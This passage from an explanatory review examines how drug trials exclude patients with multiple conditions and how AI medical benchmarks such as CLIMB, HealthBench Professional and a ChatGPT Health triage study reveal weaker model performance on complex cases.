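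In June 2010 the BMJ, which had published the study, posted an online comment by Thomas Hiemstra, a trainee kidney specialist in Cambridge. He argued that the two regions were not comparable because the Canadian study covered only older patients. Wei's team had also counted events in six-month blocks, rather than the four-month blocks used in Ontario, which makes a real rise easier to miss. From April 2004 the National Health Service paid family doctors to do these blood tests, so the later increase in testing may have had little to do with spironolactone, although the payment cannot explain the doubling by 2001.

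Hiemstra's last objection was that 76% of the heart failure patients who developed hyperkalaemia had an earlier creatinine reading above 220 µmol/l, almost exactly the level at which RALES excluded people. He thought the Scottish data therefore reinforced the Canadian warning about patients with kidney disease. He added that nobody knew whether spironolactone lengthened such patients' lives, since the trial had left them out.

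The 76% may include patients who met the trial's criteria when they started the drug, because the high reading could have come at any time before the hyperkalaemia. The figure is also a share of the people who were harmed, so it does not give the risk for a patient with kidney disease who takes spironolactone. *Long-Term Effects of Spironolactone on Kidney Function and Hyperkalemia-Associated Hospitalization* estimates that risk more directly. Among patients with chronic kidney disease, those on the drug had 55 admissions for hyperkalaemia per 1,000 person-years, compared with 19 for those not taking it. Doctors had chosen who received the drug, but the gap remained about threefold after adjustment, and it widened at higher doses.

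Villacorta and Villacorta cite an American study in which prescriptions of the drug rose sevenfold after RALES, and 31% of the patients who received it had a creatinine or potassium level that would have excluded them from the trial. They argue that doctors misused a good drug and that exaggerated fear of hyperkalaemia now keeps it from patients who would benefit. Wei and colleagues mention an American registry for 2005 to 2007 that gives this view some support, since fewer than a third of eligible patients received a drug of this class.

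Under the European guideline that Villacorta and Villacorta describe, doctors should halve the dose if potassium reaches 5.6 mmol/l and stop the drug if it exceeds 6.0. This works for hyperkalaemia because a cheap blood test detects it before the patient is ill, but many other side effects can't be detected that early.

### Serious adverse events in trials and in routine care

Spironolactone is only one drug, and researchers studied it because something seemed to have gone wrong. *Assessing trial representativeness using serious adverse events* (Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues, 2022) looked for a sign of the same problem across 483 drug trials, which covered 21 conditions and 636,267 participants.

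Their method relies on the rule that trials must record every serious adverse event, including any death or emergency stay in hospital, whether or not the drug caused it. If a trial's participants are like ordinary patients with the disease, they should have such events about as often as those patients die or enter hospital. Hanlon's team calculated the expected number of events from the Welsh records used in their 2019 study, matched it to each trial's age and sex mix, and divided the observed number by the expected number.

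Trial participants had fewer events than expected for 18 of the 21 conditions, and the difference was statistically clear for 12 of those. The median ratio of observed to expected events was 0.60, with ratios of 0.46 in type 2 diabetes and 0.27 in dementia. For the 125 trials with data on individuals, the researchers also adjusted for how many conditions each person had. This brought the ratios closer to one, but most stayed below it, so participants were healthier in ways that a count of diseases does not capture.

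The ratios describe the participants' general health and do not measure harm from the drugs. Event rates were usually similar in the treated and untreated groups. Other factors, such as better care during a trial or incomplete reporting by its sponsor, may also explain some of the gap. Even so, a healthier group of participants can make a drug look safer in absolute terms. Suppose 5% of the people in a dementia trial would have a serious event without the drug, and the drug raises that risk by a fifth, or one percentage point. At a ratio of 0.27, about 18.5% of similar patients outside the trial would have such an event without the drug, so the same relative increase adds 3.7 points.

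Trials of the same disease varied widely, and a later study shows that some match ordinary patients well. In *Assessing the representativeness of trials of Sodium-glucose Cotransporter-2 inhibitors*, Hanlon, Wightman and colleagues (2025) compared the 41,395 participants in 25 trials of SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys, with 29,544 people in Wales whose doctors had prescribed these drugs.

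In most of the trials, participants had 40% to 60% fewer comorbidities than Welsh patients who met the same entry criteria, and often only a quarter to a half of the expected serious adverse events. The written criteria explained little of this, because Welsh patients who qualified had only 10% to 20% fewer comorbidities than those who did not. Most of the selection must therefore have happened during recruitment.

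Investigators in four large trials designed to measure heart or kidney outcomes deliberately recruited people at high risk, and the participants had only about 20% fewer comorbidities than eligible patients in Wales. Serious adverse events, deaths and heart attacks or strokes were at least as common in these trials as in routine care. This is reassuring about the advice that doctors follow, because guideline authors give these trials particular weight. But although the participants had a similar number of comorbidities to the Welsh patients, they had more heart disease and fewer conditions unrelated to the heart or kidneys. The comparison also leaves out frail patients whose doctors chose not to prescribe the drugs.

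### Harm from cancer drugs by patient risk

To find out whether trials understate harm, researchers must separate the events a drug causes from those that would have happened without it. Abaluck, Agha and Shah (2025) did this for cancer drugs in *Trials Avoid High Risk Patients and Underestimate Drug Harms*, using American cancer registries and Medicare claims. They counted hospital admissions for problems these drugs can cause, such as infections and kidney injury.

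They first predicted each patient's risk of such an admission in the three months after starting treatment, using age, sex, frailty and 21 other conditions. Each prediction came from a model that had not been trained on that patient's data. Frailty and chronic kidney disease were the strongest predictors.

A frail patient might have been hospitalized even without the drug, so a high predicted risk does not prove that the drug does more harm. Abaluck and colleagues therefore compared patients who had just started a drug with patients who had the same type and stage of cancer and the same time since diagnosis, but who would start a month or more later. Admission rates in the two groups had followed similar paths until the first group started treatment. Starting treatment raised the risk of admission by 2.4 percentage points a month, from a base of about 1 point.

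The increase was 1.4 points a month for patients at the 10th percentile of predicted risk and 3.6 points for those at the 90th. When a drug's harm varies with predicted risk in this way, a trial that leaves out high-risk patients makes the drug look safer than it is.

Abaluck and colleagues then used the trial numbers on Medicare claims to identify 852 people in 112 cancer trials. An oncologist read the trials' entry criteria to work out which patients each treatment was meant for. Among those patients, 0.8% of people at the 10th percentile of risk of harm had joined a trial, compared with 0.2% at the 90th.

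Average predicted harm was 2.2 points a month for trial participants and 2.5 points for the whole target population, a gap of 15%. That gap amounts to one more admission a year for every 25 patients treated. It is fairly small because most patients are not at either extreme. At the 90th percentile, predicted harm is more than 60% above the average for trial participants.

Recruiting a better mix of ages, sexes and races would not solve the under-enrolment of high-risk patients. When the researchers adjusted for all three, the link between risk and enrolment weakened by only about a fifth. Reporting results separately for high-risk patients would require larger trials under present recruitment, because the riskiest 30% of the target population make up only 15% of participants. A trial would need about 2,270 people to measure harm in that group reliably, twice as many as with representative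 enrolment.

The 15% figure comes from comparing predictions, because the researchers did not measure the harm that trial participants suffered. Everyone in the data was at least 66, and the estimate of harm comes only from people who began treatment three to six months after diagnosis. For early-stage cancers, the target population also includes patients who might never have received the drug. The method cannot show benefits that take years to appear, so it does not show whether high-risk patients would be better off untreated. The researchers also could not tell whether companies, doctors or patients were responsible for the low enrolment.

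### Checking who takes a drug after approval

Abaluck and colleagues propose that a company should state before a trial which patients the drug is for, and report how those patients' predicted risk compares with that of the people enrolled. After approval, regulators would check whether the patients who take the drug match the company's description, and could fine the company if they don't. The US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance in 2024 that asked companies to set enrolment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity, but withdrew it in 2025.

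Such checks protect patients only if someone makes them promptly. The rise in admissions in Ontario was visible in the province's records within months of RALES, but the study that reported it appeared almost five years after the trial. A single check may not be enough, because the mix of patients taking a drug changes as it becomes popular. In Wales, the share of people with type 2 diabetes on an SGLT2 inhibitor grew from 1.5% in 2015 to 11.4% in 2024, and the average number of comorbidities among those prescribed one rose from 2.7 to 3.6.

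## What pooled trial data say about patients with several conditions

Data from completed trials suggest that a drug's average benefit often carries over to patients with several conditions, at least when the number of conditions is modest. For example, if a drug lowers blood pressure equally well in people with one condition and people with four, the trial's average result holds for both groups, even if few people with four conditions took part. Trials admit few of the most complex patients, and some drugs do those patients more harm, but the drugs may still benefit them as much as anyone else.

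The strongest evidence comes from *Treatment effect modification due to comorbidity* (Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues, 2023). Published trial reports rarely break results down by comorbidity, so the researchers obtained individual records for 128,331 participants in 120 industry-funded drug trials.

### Measuring whether comorbidity changes a drug's effect

An interaction term estimates how much a treatment's effect changes when something about the patient changes. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points more than a placebo in patients with no other condition, 9 points more in those with one, and 8 points more in those with two. The effect shrinks by one point with each extra condition, so the interaction term is 1. If the drug worked equally well in all these patients, the term would be zero.

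In a statistical model, the term appears as d in this equation:

outcome = a + b × treatment + c × comorbidities + d × (treatment × comorbidities)

Here treatment is 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for the rest. The drug's effect is b in a patient with no comorbidities and b + dm in a patient with m of them. In the example, b is −10 and d is +1. The term c is included because sicker patients may have worse results with or without the drug.

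Hanlon and colleagues estimated d in each trial, adjusting for age and sex, then combined the estimates for each class of drug in each condition. They repeated the analysis with three measures of comorbidity: a count of conditions from a list of 21, the presence or absence of each of the six most common, and test results such as kidney function. The third measure partly fills the gap that their 2019 study left on kidney disease. If a trial had tested several doses, they used the highest to maximize their chance of finding a difference.

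To compare results measured in different units, the researchers divided most of them by the smallest change that matters clinically. For HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, that change is 4 mmol/mol. They found no evidence that comorbidity changed the benefit of any treatment, whichever measure they used.

### A precise result and an imprecise one

"No evidence of a difference" can mean that the difference is negligible or that the data are too sparse to detect one. The pooled trials include examples of both. In this table, a positive interaction term means that the drug works less well with each extra condition.

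| | SGLT2 inhibitors for type 2 diabetes | Corticosteroids for asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 12 | 2 |
| Interaction term | 0.004 | −0.22 |
| 95% interval | −0.01 to 0.02 | −1.07 to 0.54 |

For the diabetes drugs, even the upper end of the interval, a loss of 0.02 per condition, is only 0.08 mmol/mol of HbA1c. A patient with three extra conditions would lose about 0.24 mmol/mol of benefit, or 6% of the smallest change that matters. The analysis was also sensitive enough to detect that these drugs lower HbA1c by 0.28 mmol/mol less for every 15 years of age, a difference too small to affect treatment.

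The asthma result is too uncertain to show whether other conditions change the drugs' benefit. The interval for two extra conditions runs from a reduction of more than a clinically important amount to an increase of twice that amount. Only 2.9% of participants in the asthma trials had three or more comorbidities, compared with 23.8% in the diabetes trials. For a patient with three other conditions, a doctor can reasonably rely on the diabetes drugs' average effect on blood sugar, but has much less support for relying on the average for the asthma drugs.

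Most of the trials measured markers of disease, such as blood sugar or lung function. Seventeen counted events that patients would notice, such as migraines, spinal fractures, blood clots and bleeding. Hanlon and colleagues found no clear interaction in these either, but one estimate was borderline. In two trials comparing the anticoagulant dabigatran with heparin, the odds ratio for bleeding rose by 6% with each extra condition (95% interval 0% to 12%). Bleeding was the only harm the researchers examined, so their results are much stronger evidence of equal benefit than of equal safety.

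An earlier review, *The Effects of Comorbidity on the Benefits and Harms of Treatment* (Fried, O'Leary and colleagues, 2014), was limited to outcomes that matter directly to patients. It covered 25 studies that compared a treatment's benefit in people with and without a second condition. The benefit was similar in 19 studies, greater with the second condition in four, and smaller or absent in two. These results broadly agree with the pooled trials, although the studies usually considered only one extra condition, most often diabetes.

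The exceptions in that review mostly involved severe illness. Several studies found that statins did not help people with end-stage kidney disease. Only one study measured patients' overall burden of illness. In that study, people with diabetes who reached a strict blood sugar target had fewer cardiovascular events if their comorbidity was low or moderate, but not if it was high.

### Patients missing from the pooled data

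Few participants in the 120 trials had more than three comorbidities, and people with five or more were rare, though they are common in ordinary practice. The interaction term also assumes that each extra condition changes the effect by the same amount. These data would therefore not show whether a drug that works equally well in patients with zero to three conditions fails in those with six.

Pooled data also lack the patients whom trials excluded or never invited. A trial participant with four well-controlled conditions may respond differently to treatment from a housebound patient with the same four. All the pooled trials had commercial sponsors, and Hanlon and colleagues warn that trials with broader entry criteria might show differences that these did not.

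A count of conditions can hide opposite effects. If arthritis strengthened a drug's effect and depression weakened it, the interaction term for the count could be close to zero. The researchers reduced this risk by testing the six most common comorbidities separately, but they did not test particular combinations.

More data from similar trials would make the asthma estimate more precise but would still include few of the sickest patients. In *Rethinking clinical trials in the multimorbidity era*, González-González, Fabbri and colleagues (2026) call for trials designed for people with multimorbidity, with subgroups chosen in advance and measures of how burdensome patients find their care.

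### When the same relative effect leads to a different decision

A drug may not be worth taking for everyone, even if its relative effect is the same for everyone. For example, a drug might cut the risk of a heart attack by 25% and cause serious bleeding in 2% of the people who take it. One patient has a 20% risk of a heart attack without the drug, and another has a 4% risk. A third also has a 20% risk but is frail, so their risk of serious bleeding from the drug is 6%.

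| Per 1,000 similar patients | Higher risk | Lower risk | Higher risk and frail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks without the drug | 200 | 40 | 200 |
| Heart attacks with the drug | 150 | 30 | 150 |
| Heart attacks prevented | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Serious bleeds caused | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Net change in serious events | 30 fewer | 10 more | 10 more |

If a bleed is as bad as a heart attack, the first patient should take the drug and the other two should not. The drug's benefit equals its harm when a quarter of the untreated risk equals the risk of a bleed, which happens at an untreated risk of 8% for most patients and 24% for frail ones. For someone who considers a bleed half as bad as a heart attack, these thresholds fall to 4% and 12%.

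The frail patient's extra risk of harm is hypothetical, but the pattern is realistic. Abaluck and colleagues found that cancer drugs caused more hospital admissions in patients at higher predicted risk. An interaction term of zero for the drug's benefit would not reveal this difference in harm.

Hanlon and colleagues discuss a real case in which it is uncertain whether a treatment's benefits outweigh its risks. After a heart attack, taking two anti-clotting drugs instead of one generally does more good than harm. People with COPD are more likely than others to die of heart disease, which favours two drugs. But they are also more likely to die of something else, which leaves less time for the second drug to help. The relative effect measured in trials is not enough to determine which of these matters more.

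The relative effect in the table is constant, but the absolute benefit differs fivefold. Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues (2020) explain in the companion paper to *The predictive approaches to treatment effect heterogeneity (PATH) statement* that when untreated risks differ, a treatment's effect can be constant on at most one scale.

Based on their result, Hanlon and colleagues suggest that guideline authors could combine the relative effect from trials with ordinary patients' risks of the disease, of side effects and of death from other causes. Routine records can supply these risks. This would give a separate estimate of net benefit for people with multimorbidity, without requiring a new trial for every combination of conditions. The estimate would be least reliable for patients with more conditions than the trial participants had.

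### Chance findings and missed differences in subgroups

It would be more direct to report each trial's result for every kind of patient, but researchers have learned to distrust such results. The best-known demonstration comes from the Second International Study of Infarct Survival (ISIS-2), which randomly assigned about 17,000 people with a suspected heart attack to take aspirin or a placebo for a month. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) describes how the investigators divided the patients by star sign.

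| Star sign | Deaths on aspirin | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 of 8,587 (9.4%) | 1,016 of 8,600 (11.8%) |

Aspirin appeared useless for Libras and Geminis but appeared to halve the death rate among Capricorns. The investigators had chosen star signs to show that chance alone can produce such differences. If aspirin worked equally well for everyone and the signs were equally common, each sign would have about a 7% chance of showing no benefit. The chance that at least one of the twelve signs would show no benefit is about 56%.

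The more subgroups researchers examine, the more likely they are to find a striking result by chance, which is known as the problem of multiple comparisons. An evaluator who breaks down an AI system's benchmark score by a dozen user groups takes the same risk. In medicine, the error is harder to spot when the subgroup is medically plausible. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 study of 585 patients, only 179 of them women, which suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke"). The US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for this purpose in men only, and did not include women until 1998.

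Subgroup analyses also miss real differences. Sponsors usually make a trial just large enough to detect its overall effect, but according to Kent and colleagues, detecting a difference between two subgroups takes at least four times as many patients. When a trial is split evenly, each half's estimate has twice the variance of the overall result. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the difference has four times the overall variance.

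The factor of four applies only if the subgroups are equal in size and the difference between them is as large as the drug's overall effect. If the difference is half as large, the factor is 16. If the difference is as large as the overall effect but only a tenth of the participants have the comorbidity, the factor is about 11, so a trial that needed 2,000 people to detect its overall effect would need about 22,000. Patients with several conditions are scarce in trials, so researchers can easily miss a difference that affects them.

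Peto therefore advises doctors to give little weight to subgroup results. He would normally apply the trial's overall relative effect to everyone and use each patient's own risk to estimate the absolute benefit, as in the worked example. This avoids most chance findings, but it depends on the relative effect being constant and doesn't test whether it is.

### Grouping patients by predicted risk

A panel of 16 experts recommended a way to test whether a treatment's effect differs between patients in *The predictive approaches to treatment effect heterogeneity (PATH) statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020). The panel objected to dividing patients into subgroups by one characteristic at a time. A 75-year-old woman with diabetes belongs to the subgroups for older people, women and people with diabetes, and the results for each may suggest a different effect for her. Her doctor needs an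 estimate that accounts for all three characteristics together.

In the panel's preferred method, researchers use many characteristics to predict each participant's risk of the outcome, such as death or a stroke, ideally with a formula that other researchers have already tested on different patients. They then divide the participants by predicted risk into groups, often quarters. Within each group, they compare treated with untreated patients and report the relative effect, the absolute effect and any serious harms.

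This method reduces the many possible combinations of conditions to a single scale, so the researchers can run one main test for a difference instead of dozens. They also have good reason to expect absolute benefit to differ, because a person at low risk has little to gain.

Researchers who have no existing formula can build one from the trial itself, but the panel warns against using only the untreated patients. Such a formula will partly fit chance outcomes in that group, so some of the untreated patients it labels high-risk will be people who happened to do badly. Treated patients with the same label will seem to have done better, which exaggerates the drug's benefit for high-risk patients. Using data from both groups, but leaving out who received the treatment, reduces this bias.

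The PATH statement gives the example of RITA-3, a trial that compared invasive with non-invasive treatment for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. The highest-risk eighth of patients had about eight times as many bad outcomes as the lowest-risk quarter. The benefits of invasive treatment outweighed its harms for the high-risk patients, but the low-risk patients did not benefit.

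Two people with the same predicted risk can still respond differently to a treatment. If one is at high risk because of age and the other because of failing kidneys, a drug that depends on kidney function may suit only the first. A high risk of disease also doesn't always mean a large net benefit from treatment. In atrial fibrillation, the patients most likely to have a stroke are also more likely to bleed on anticoagulants, so the panel wants researchers to report harms for each risk group.

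### How well the method has worked

Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that cited the PATH statement and used several patient characteristics together to look for differences in treatment effect. The reviewers judged that 24 found a difference that was credible and large enough to change treatment decisions. In 19 of those 24, the treatment worked on average, but between 5% and 67% of participants could expect no benefit or possibly net harm.

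The 67% comes from a trial of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, in cancer outpatients. The drug roughly halved the rate of clots overall. But among the two thirds of participants with a predicted clot risk below 8%, those who took it had more bleeding and no fewer clots.

Some research teams had instead searched for individual characteristics that change a treatment's effect, often with machine learning. Selby and colleagues rated 32% of the differences these teams claimed as credible, compared with 87% of those found by grouping patients by risk. The rating criteria explain part of that gap, because they favour testing one factor that there was already strong reason to suspect. Two of the reviewers had also helped produce the PATH statement, and studies that found no such differences may have gone unpublished.

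The review also shows that relative effects can vary with patients' risk. In ten of the 23 analyses that claimed a difference between risk groups, both the relative and absolute effects varied, and the reviewers found eight of the ten credible. In a trial of vitamin A to prevent lung disease in extremely premature babies, the half at lower risk benefited strongly, but the quarter at highest risk showed no sign of benefit. Selby and colleagues suggest that some patients at very high risk have irreversible disease or other problems that the treatment cannot influence.

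This is compatible with the pooled trials because a risk score usually includes the severity of the main disease, whereas Hanlon and colleagues mostly counted other conditions and measured markers such as blood sugar. But it means doctors should be cautious about applying the average relative effect to the sickest patients, even when a count of conditions shows no interaction.

More elaborate methods have not yet solved the problem. In *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods that predict how much each patient will benefit. They used two trials of aspirin after a stroke, with about 40,000 patients in total. In one test, they built each model on two thirds of the patients in one trial and checked it on the rest.

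The researchers' main score is how often a model correctly ranks which patients benefit more, so guessing would score 0.5. One method scored 0.97 on the patients used to build it and 0.49 on the others. All 17 methods scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on patients not used to build them, and none worked reliably when the researchers applied it from one trial to the other.

Aspirin may help most stroke patients to a similar degree, which would leave little variation for the models to detect. The models still labelled some patients as likely to be harmed, and Chen and colleagues warn that withholding aspirin from those patients could lead to worse outcomes than treating everyone.

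## AI tests that vary the complexity of the case

People testing an AI system, unlike those running a drug trial, can invent the patients. They can present an illness alone and then add a second, third or fourth, which is the most direct test of whether the system gets worse as cases become more complex. Kesmen and colleagues built the benchmark CLIMB for this purpose, and knew of no earlier one that did it for a whole consultation.

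### Building patients with one to four conditions

CLIMB's patients come from two medical sources. DDXPlus is a public collection of 1.3 million artificial patient records, each with one of 49 conditions linked to coughs, sore throats and breathing problems. ePOCT+ is a set of decision rules for diagnosing and treating sick children under 15. Researchers tested them in a trial in Tanzania.

To create a patient with three conditions, a program draws three from one of the sources, favouring common conditions and those that tend to occur together. It then merges the symptoms and medical history that the source links to each one. If the findings contradict each other, or one condition has no finding of its own, the program tries again. It also adds one or two unrelated complaints, because real patients have those too. Patients are grouped by their number of conditions, from one to four, and each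 of the two sources supplies 200 patients per group, for a total of 1,600.

Each model takes the test in two ways. In one, it receives the full record at the start. In the other, it receives only the patient's age, sex and opening complaint, and can ask up to 20 questions of a simulated patient played by another AI model. Either way, it must list every condition the patient has from a fixed set of names, without being told how many there are.

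The main measure is exact-set recovery, the share of patients for whom the model's list of diagnoses is exactly right. If a patient has bronchitis and influenza, a model fails if it answers only "bronchitis" or if it answers "bronchitis, influenza and laryngitis".

### What the average depends on

None of the six models Kesmen and colleagues tested got the exact set for more than 10% of patients when it had to interview them. Gemini-3.8-Flash had the highest average on full DDXPlus records, at 26%.

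| Conditions per patient | Gemini-3.8-Flash, full record | Gemini-3.8-Flash, interview |
|---|---|---|
| One | 76% | 22% |
| Two | 23% | 8% |
| Three | 4% | 1% |
| Four | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 26% | 8% |

The 26% does not describe any of these groups. It is the average of 76, 23, 4 and 0, and it depends on the decision to make each group a quarter of the test. Suppose that a clinic's patients are 70% people with one condition, 20% with two, 7% with three and 3% with four. The same model would then average 58%:

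0.70 × 76 + 0.20 × 23 + 0.07 × 4 + 0.03 × 0 ≈ 58

In a clinic where those four shares were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the model would average 13%. In the first clinic, it would get the full list right for only about 16% of the patients with more than one condition, though the manager might be fairly pleased with the 58% average.

The average also hides differences between models. Exact-set recovery gives no credit for a partly correct list, so Kesmen and colleagues also measured overlap, which is the number of conditions in both the model's list and the true list, divided by the number in either. On full DDXPlus records, four of the six models had almost the same average overlap.

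| Model | One condition | Four conditions | Average over all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 79% | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 64% | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 50% | 43% | 46% |

The ranking of these models on patients with one condition is reversed on patients with four. Answer length probably explains much of this. On patients with one condition, Gemini-3.8-Flash rarely added a wrong condition to the right one, which suggests that it gave short lists. A short list helps when the patient has one illness but hurts when there are four. A hospital choosing between these models for older patients would learn almost nothing from their average scores.

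Exact-set recovery falls partly because a longer list gives a model more chances to miss something. A model that found each condition 80% of the time, independently, would find all four in 41% of patients. Kesmen and colleagues checked whether the models also became worse at finding each condition. With the full DDXPlus record, the six models found the condition in 89% of patients who had only one. At that rate they would have found about 3.5 of the four conditions, on average, in the most complex patients, but they found 2.2. In interviews the expected number was 2.8 and the actual number was 1.3. This calculation assumes that the conditions in the four-condition patients are no harder to recognise on their own than those in patients with only one.

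The records were also detailed enough to give the answer. Kesmen and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on about 80,000 other patients made by the same program, which gave it the advantage of learning how the program builds patients. From the full DDXPlus record, the classifier recovered the exact set of conditions for 99.5% of patients with one condition and 79% of those with four.

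### Credit for one right answer

Many medical benchmarks have one correct diagnosis per case. If designers keep that scoring rule for patients with several conditions, a model gets credit for naming any one condition, and its score can rise as the patients become more complex.

Suppose a model finds each of a patient's conditions half the time, independently of the others. It will name at least one correct condition for 50% of patients with one condition and 94% of patients with four, because it has four chances to be right. It will find all four conditions in only 6% of the patients who have four.

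In CLIMB's interviews, models were more likely to name at least one of a patient's conditions when the patient had more of them, even though the models became worse at finding each one. The share of patients for whom a model named exactly the right set of conditions fell almost to zero. A benchmark that only checked for at least one correct condition would count many of these failures as successes and show the models doing best on the most complex users.

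The rise depends on letting the model name several conditions. When Kesmen and colleagues asked another model, Gemma-4, for only the most likely diagnosis, it named a condition the patient had in 54% of cases with one condition and 42% of cases with four. That 42% is still far above the share of four-condition patients for whom it could list every condition.

### How the second condition gets lost

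Doctors sometimes hold on to their first idea about a patient, an error called anchoring. To test GPT-5.6 for this error, Kesmen and colleagues created 195 patients who each had two equally severe conditions. The model interviewed each patient twice. One interview opened with symptoms of the first condition and the other with symptoms of the second.

GPT-5.6 named the condition behind the opening symptoms in 65% of interviews and the other condition in 32%. It named both in only 17%, although it was instructed not to stop after finding one likely diagnosis. Gemma-4 had a smaller gap, naming the condition behind the opening symptoms in 58% of interviews and the other in 41%.

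Asking more questions did not help much. On the main DDXPlus cases, GPT-5.6 typically stopped after seven questions. When the researchers made it continue towards 20, it added mostly wrong diagnoses. By the end, its working list for a patient with four conditions included 1.9 of the four on average.

A model can miss a patient's second condition by asking the wrong questions or by misreading the answers. To separate these causes, the researchers had either GPT-5.6 or a decision tree question patients about seven respiratory conditions. The decision tree is a simple program that always asks the question expected to narrow down the diagnosis most. Either GPT-5.6 or a statistical classifier then made a diagnosis from the answers. The table gives exact-set recovery for patients with two conditions, meaning how often the diagnosis included both conditions and no others.

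| Evidence | GPT-5.6 makes the diagnosis | Classifier makes the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to GPT-5.6's questions | 14% | 46% |
| Answers to the decision tree's questions | 23% | 73% |
| Full record | 26% | 79% |

The tree asked better questions than GPT-5.6, even though it asked about eight per patient and GPT-5.6 nearly always asked 20. Better questions raised GPT-5.6's score by only nine points, whereas giving the classifier the evidence GPT-5.6 had gathered raised the score by 32. GPT-5.6's larger problem was using what it had been told. The classifier had again trained on patients from the same program, so the 32-point gap is weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 would compare with a doctor.

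### How far the CLIMB results apply

No doctors took the test, so nobody knows what a good score would be. The patients are also unlike most people with multimorbidity. Many have several short-term illnesses at once, such as influenza with an ear infection, and the ePOCT+ patients are all children. DDXPlus has no data on which conditions occur together, so the researchers used an AI model to estimate this. Clinicians checked the model's list of impossible pairs but did not review every patient.

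In a small trial before the main test, the simulated patient correctly confirmed every symptom it had, but wrongly claimed about one in six of the symptoms it did not have. These errors may account for some of the drop between full records and interviews. They can't explain the results of the decision tree experiment, because a program answered directly from the record.

The models were weak even on simple patients. Among patients with one condition and a full DDXPlus record, GPT-5.6 named that condition and no others for only 30%. In most of its failures it probably found the condition but added others, since the six models listed about two conditions for each patient who had one. A doctor might consider some of the extra conditions worth ruling out. Scores this low leave little room to measure a further decline, and a model that lists too many conditions for simple patients may behave differently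 from a stronger one.

Kesmen and colleagues also ran the models with reasoning (the step-by-step working a model does before it answers) switched off or at its lowest setting. They did this partly to save money and partly because earlier research had found that reasoning does not prevent models from losing accuracy in long conversations. That research does not cover the full-record test, which has no conversation and where reasoning might help a good deal. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have also overtaken the six tested in CLIMB. The benchmark is good evidence that average scores hid a steep fall with complexity for these models at these settings. Someone would have to run it again to find out how much of the fall remains.

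### Multisystem questions in HealthBench Professional

*InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) provides some evidence on newer models. It ranked 22 models on five medical benchmarks. Gemini 4 Argon came first, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the leader on CLIMB's full DDXPlus records, came eleventh.

One of the five benchmarks, HealthBench Professional, consists of 525 conversations in which a clinician asks an AI model for help. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, with points for meeting them, and an AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets. The collaboration sorted the questions into 14 categories, mostly by body system, and reported scores for its ten highest-ranked models. Questions about systemic or multisystem illness had the lowest median score, 42.2 out of 100, followed by digestive questions at 44.5. Urinary questions had the highest, at 66.8.

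A low score could mean that the models are weak on these questions or that the questions are harder for anyone. In another category, individual models' results help to show which explanation is right. Five of the ten models did worst on questions about the immune and lymphatic systems, scoring 20.8 to 43.1, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78.3 on the same questions, its best result in any category. The questions were clearly answerable, so the low scores reflect weaknesses in those five models.

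There is no such contrast for multisystem questions. Each of the five top-ranked models scored lowest in this category, and the best score was GPT-6 Astra's 55.4. The models may share a weakness, the questions may be harder, or the physicians may have written stricter criteria for them. Researchers could decide between these explanations by having doctors answer the same questions under the same scoring, or by writing matched questions with and without the second body system.

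The scoring rules may contribute to lower scores on multisystem questions. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, and a proper answer about several organs may need to be longer. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examined criteria that bundle several requirements with wording such as "all of the following", where an answer that meets three out of four gets nothing. Splitting these criteria into separate items and regrading the same answers raised scores by 18.9 points on the affected conversations. Splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points. A category with many "all of" criteria would therefore look harder than it is, but the results are not broken down by body system, so they don't show whether this happened to multisystem questions. The ranking of the six models did not change, which makes comparing two models on the same questions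 safer than comparing one model on two categories.

The "multisystem" label also does not indicate how many conditions a patient has. Lupus is one disease that can damage the skin, joints and kidneys, while a person with asthma and chronic bronchitis has two conditions in one system. The collaboration counted 97 systemic or multisystem tasks across all five benchmarks but did not report how many were in HealthBench Professional. It advises reporting such counts and warns that differences in content and scoring limit comparisons between categories. The score of 42.2 is a good reason to test complex patients properly, but it is weak evidence that complexity caused the low result.

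### Triage errors by urgency

A case can be complex because the patient has several conditions, or because the danger lies in how an illness is developing. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that gives health advice to the public. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well it judged the urgency of cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

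Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results or examination findings. Three physicians decided how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers then varied details such as the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient would struggle to get to a doctor. This produced 16 variants of each version and 960 responses. The results below are for the half of the responses that concerned cases with a single correct answer.

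| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |
| All clear cases | 480 | 66.2% | 9.0% | 24.8% |

Overall, 9% of responses were not urgent enough, but in emergencies, where a delay can kill, the figure was 52%. Most of the responses that were too urgent recommended an ordinary appointment for people who could have stayed at home, and none sent those people to an emergency department.

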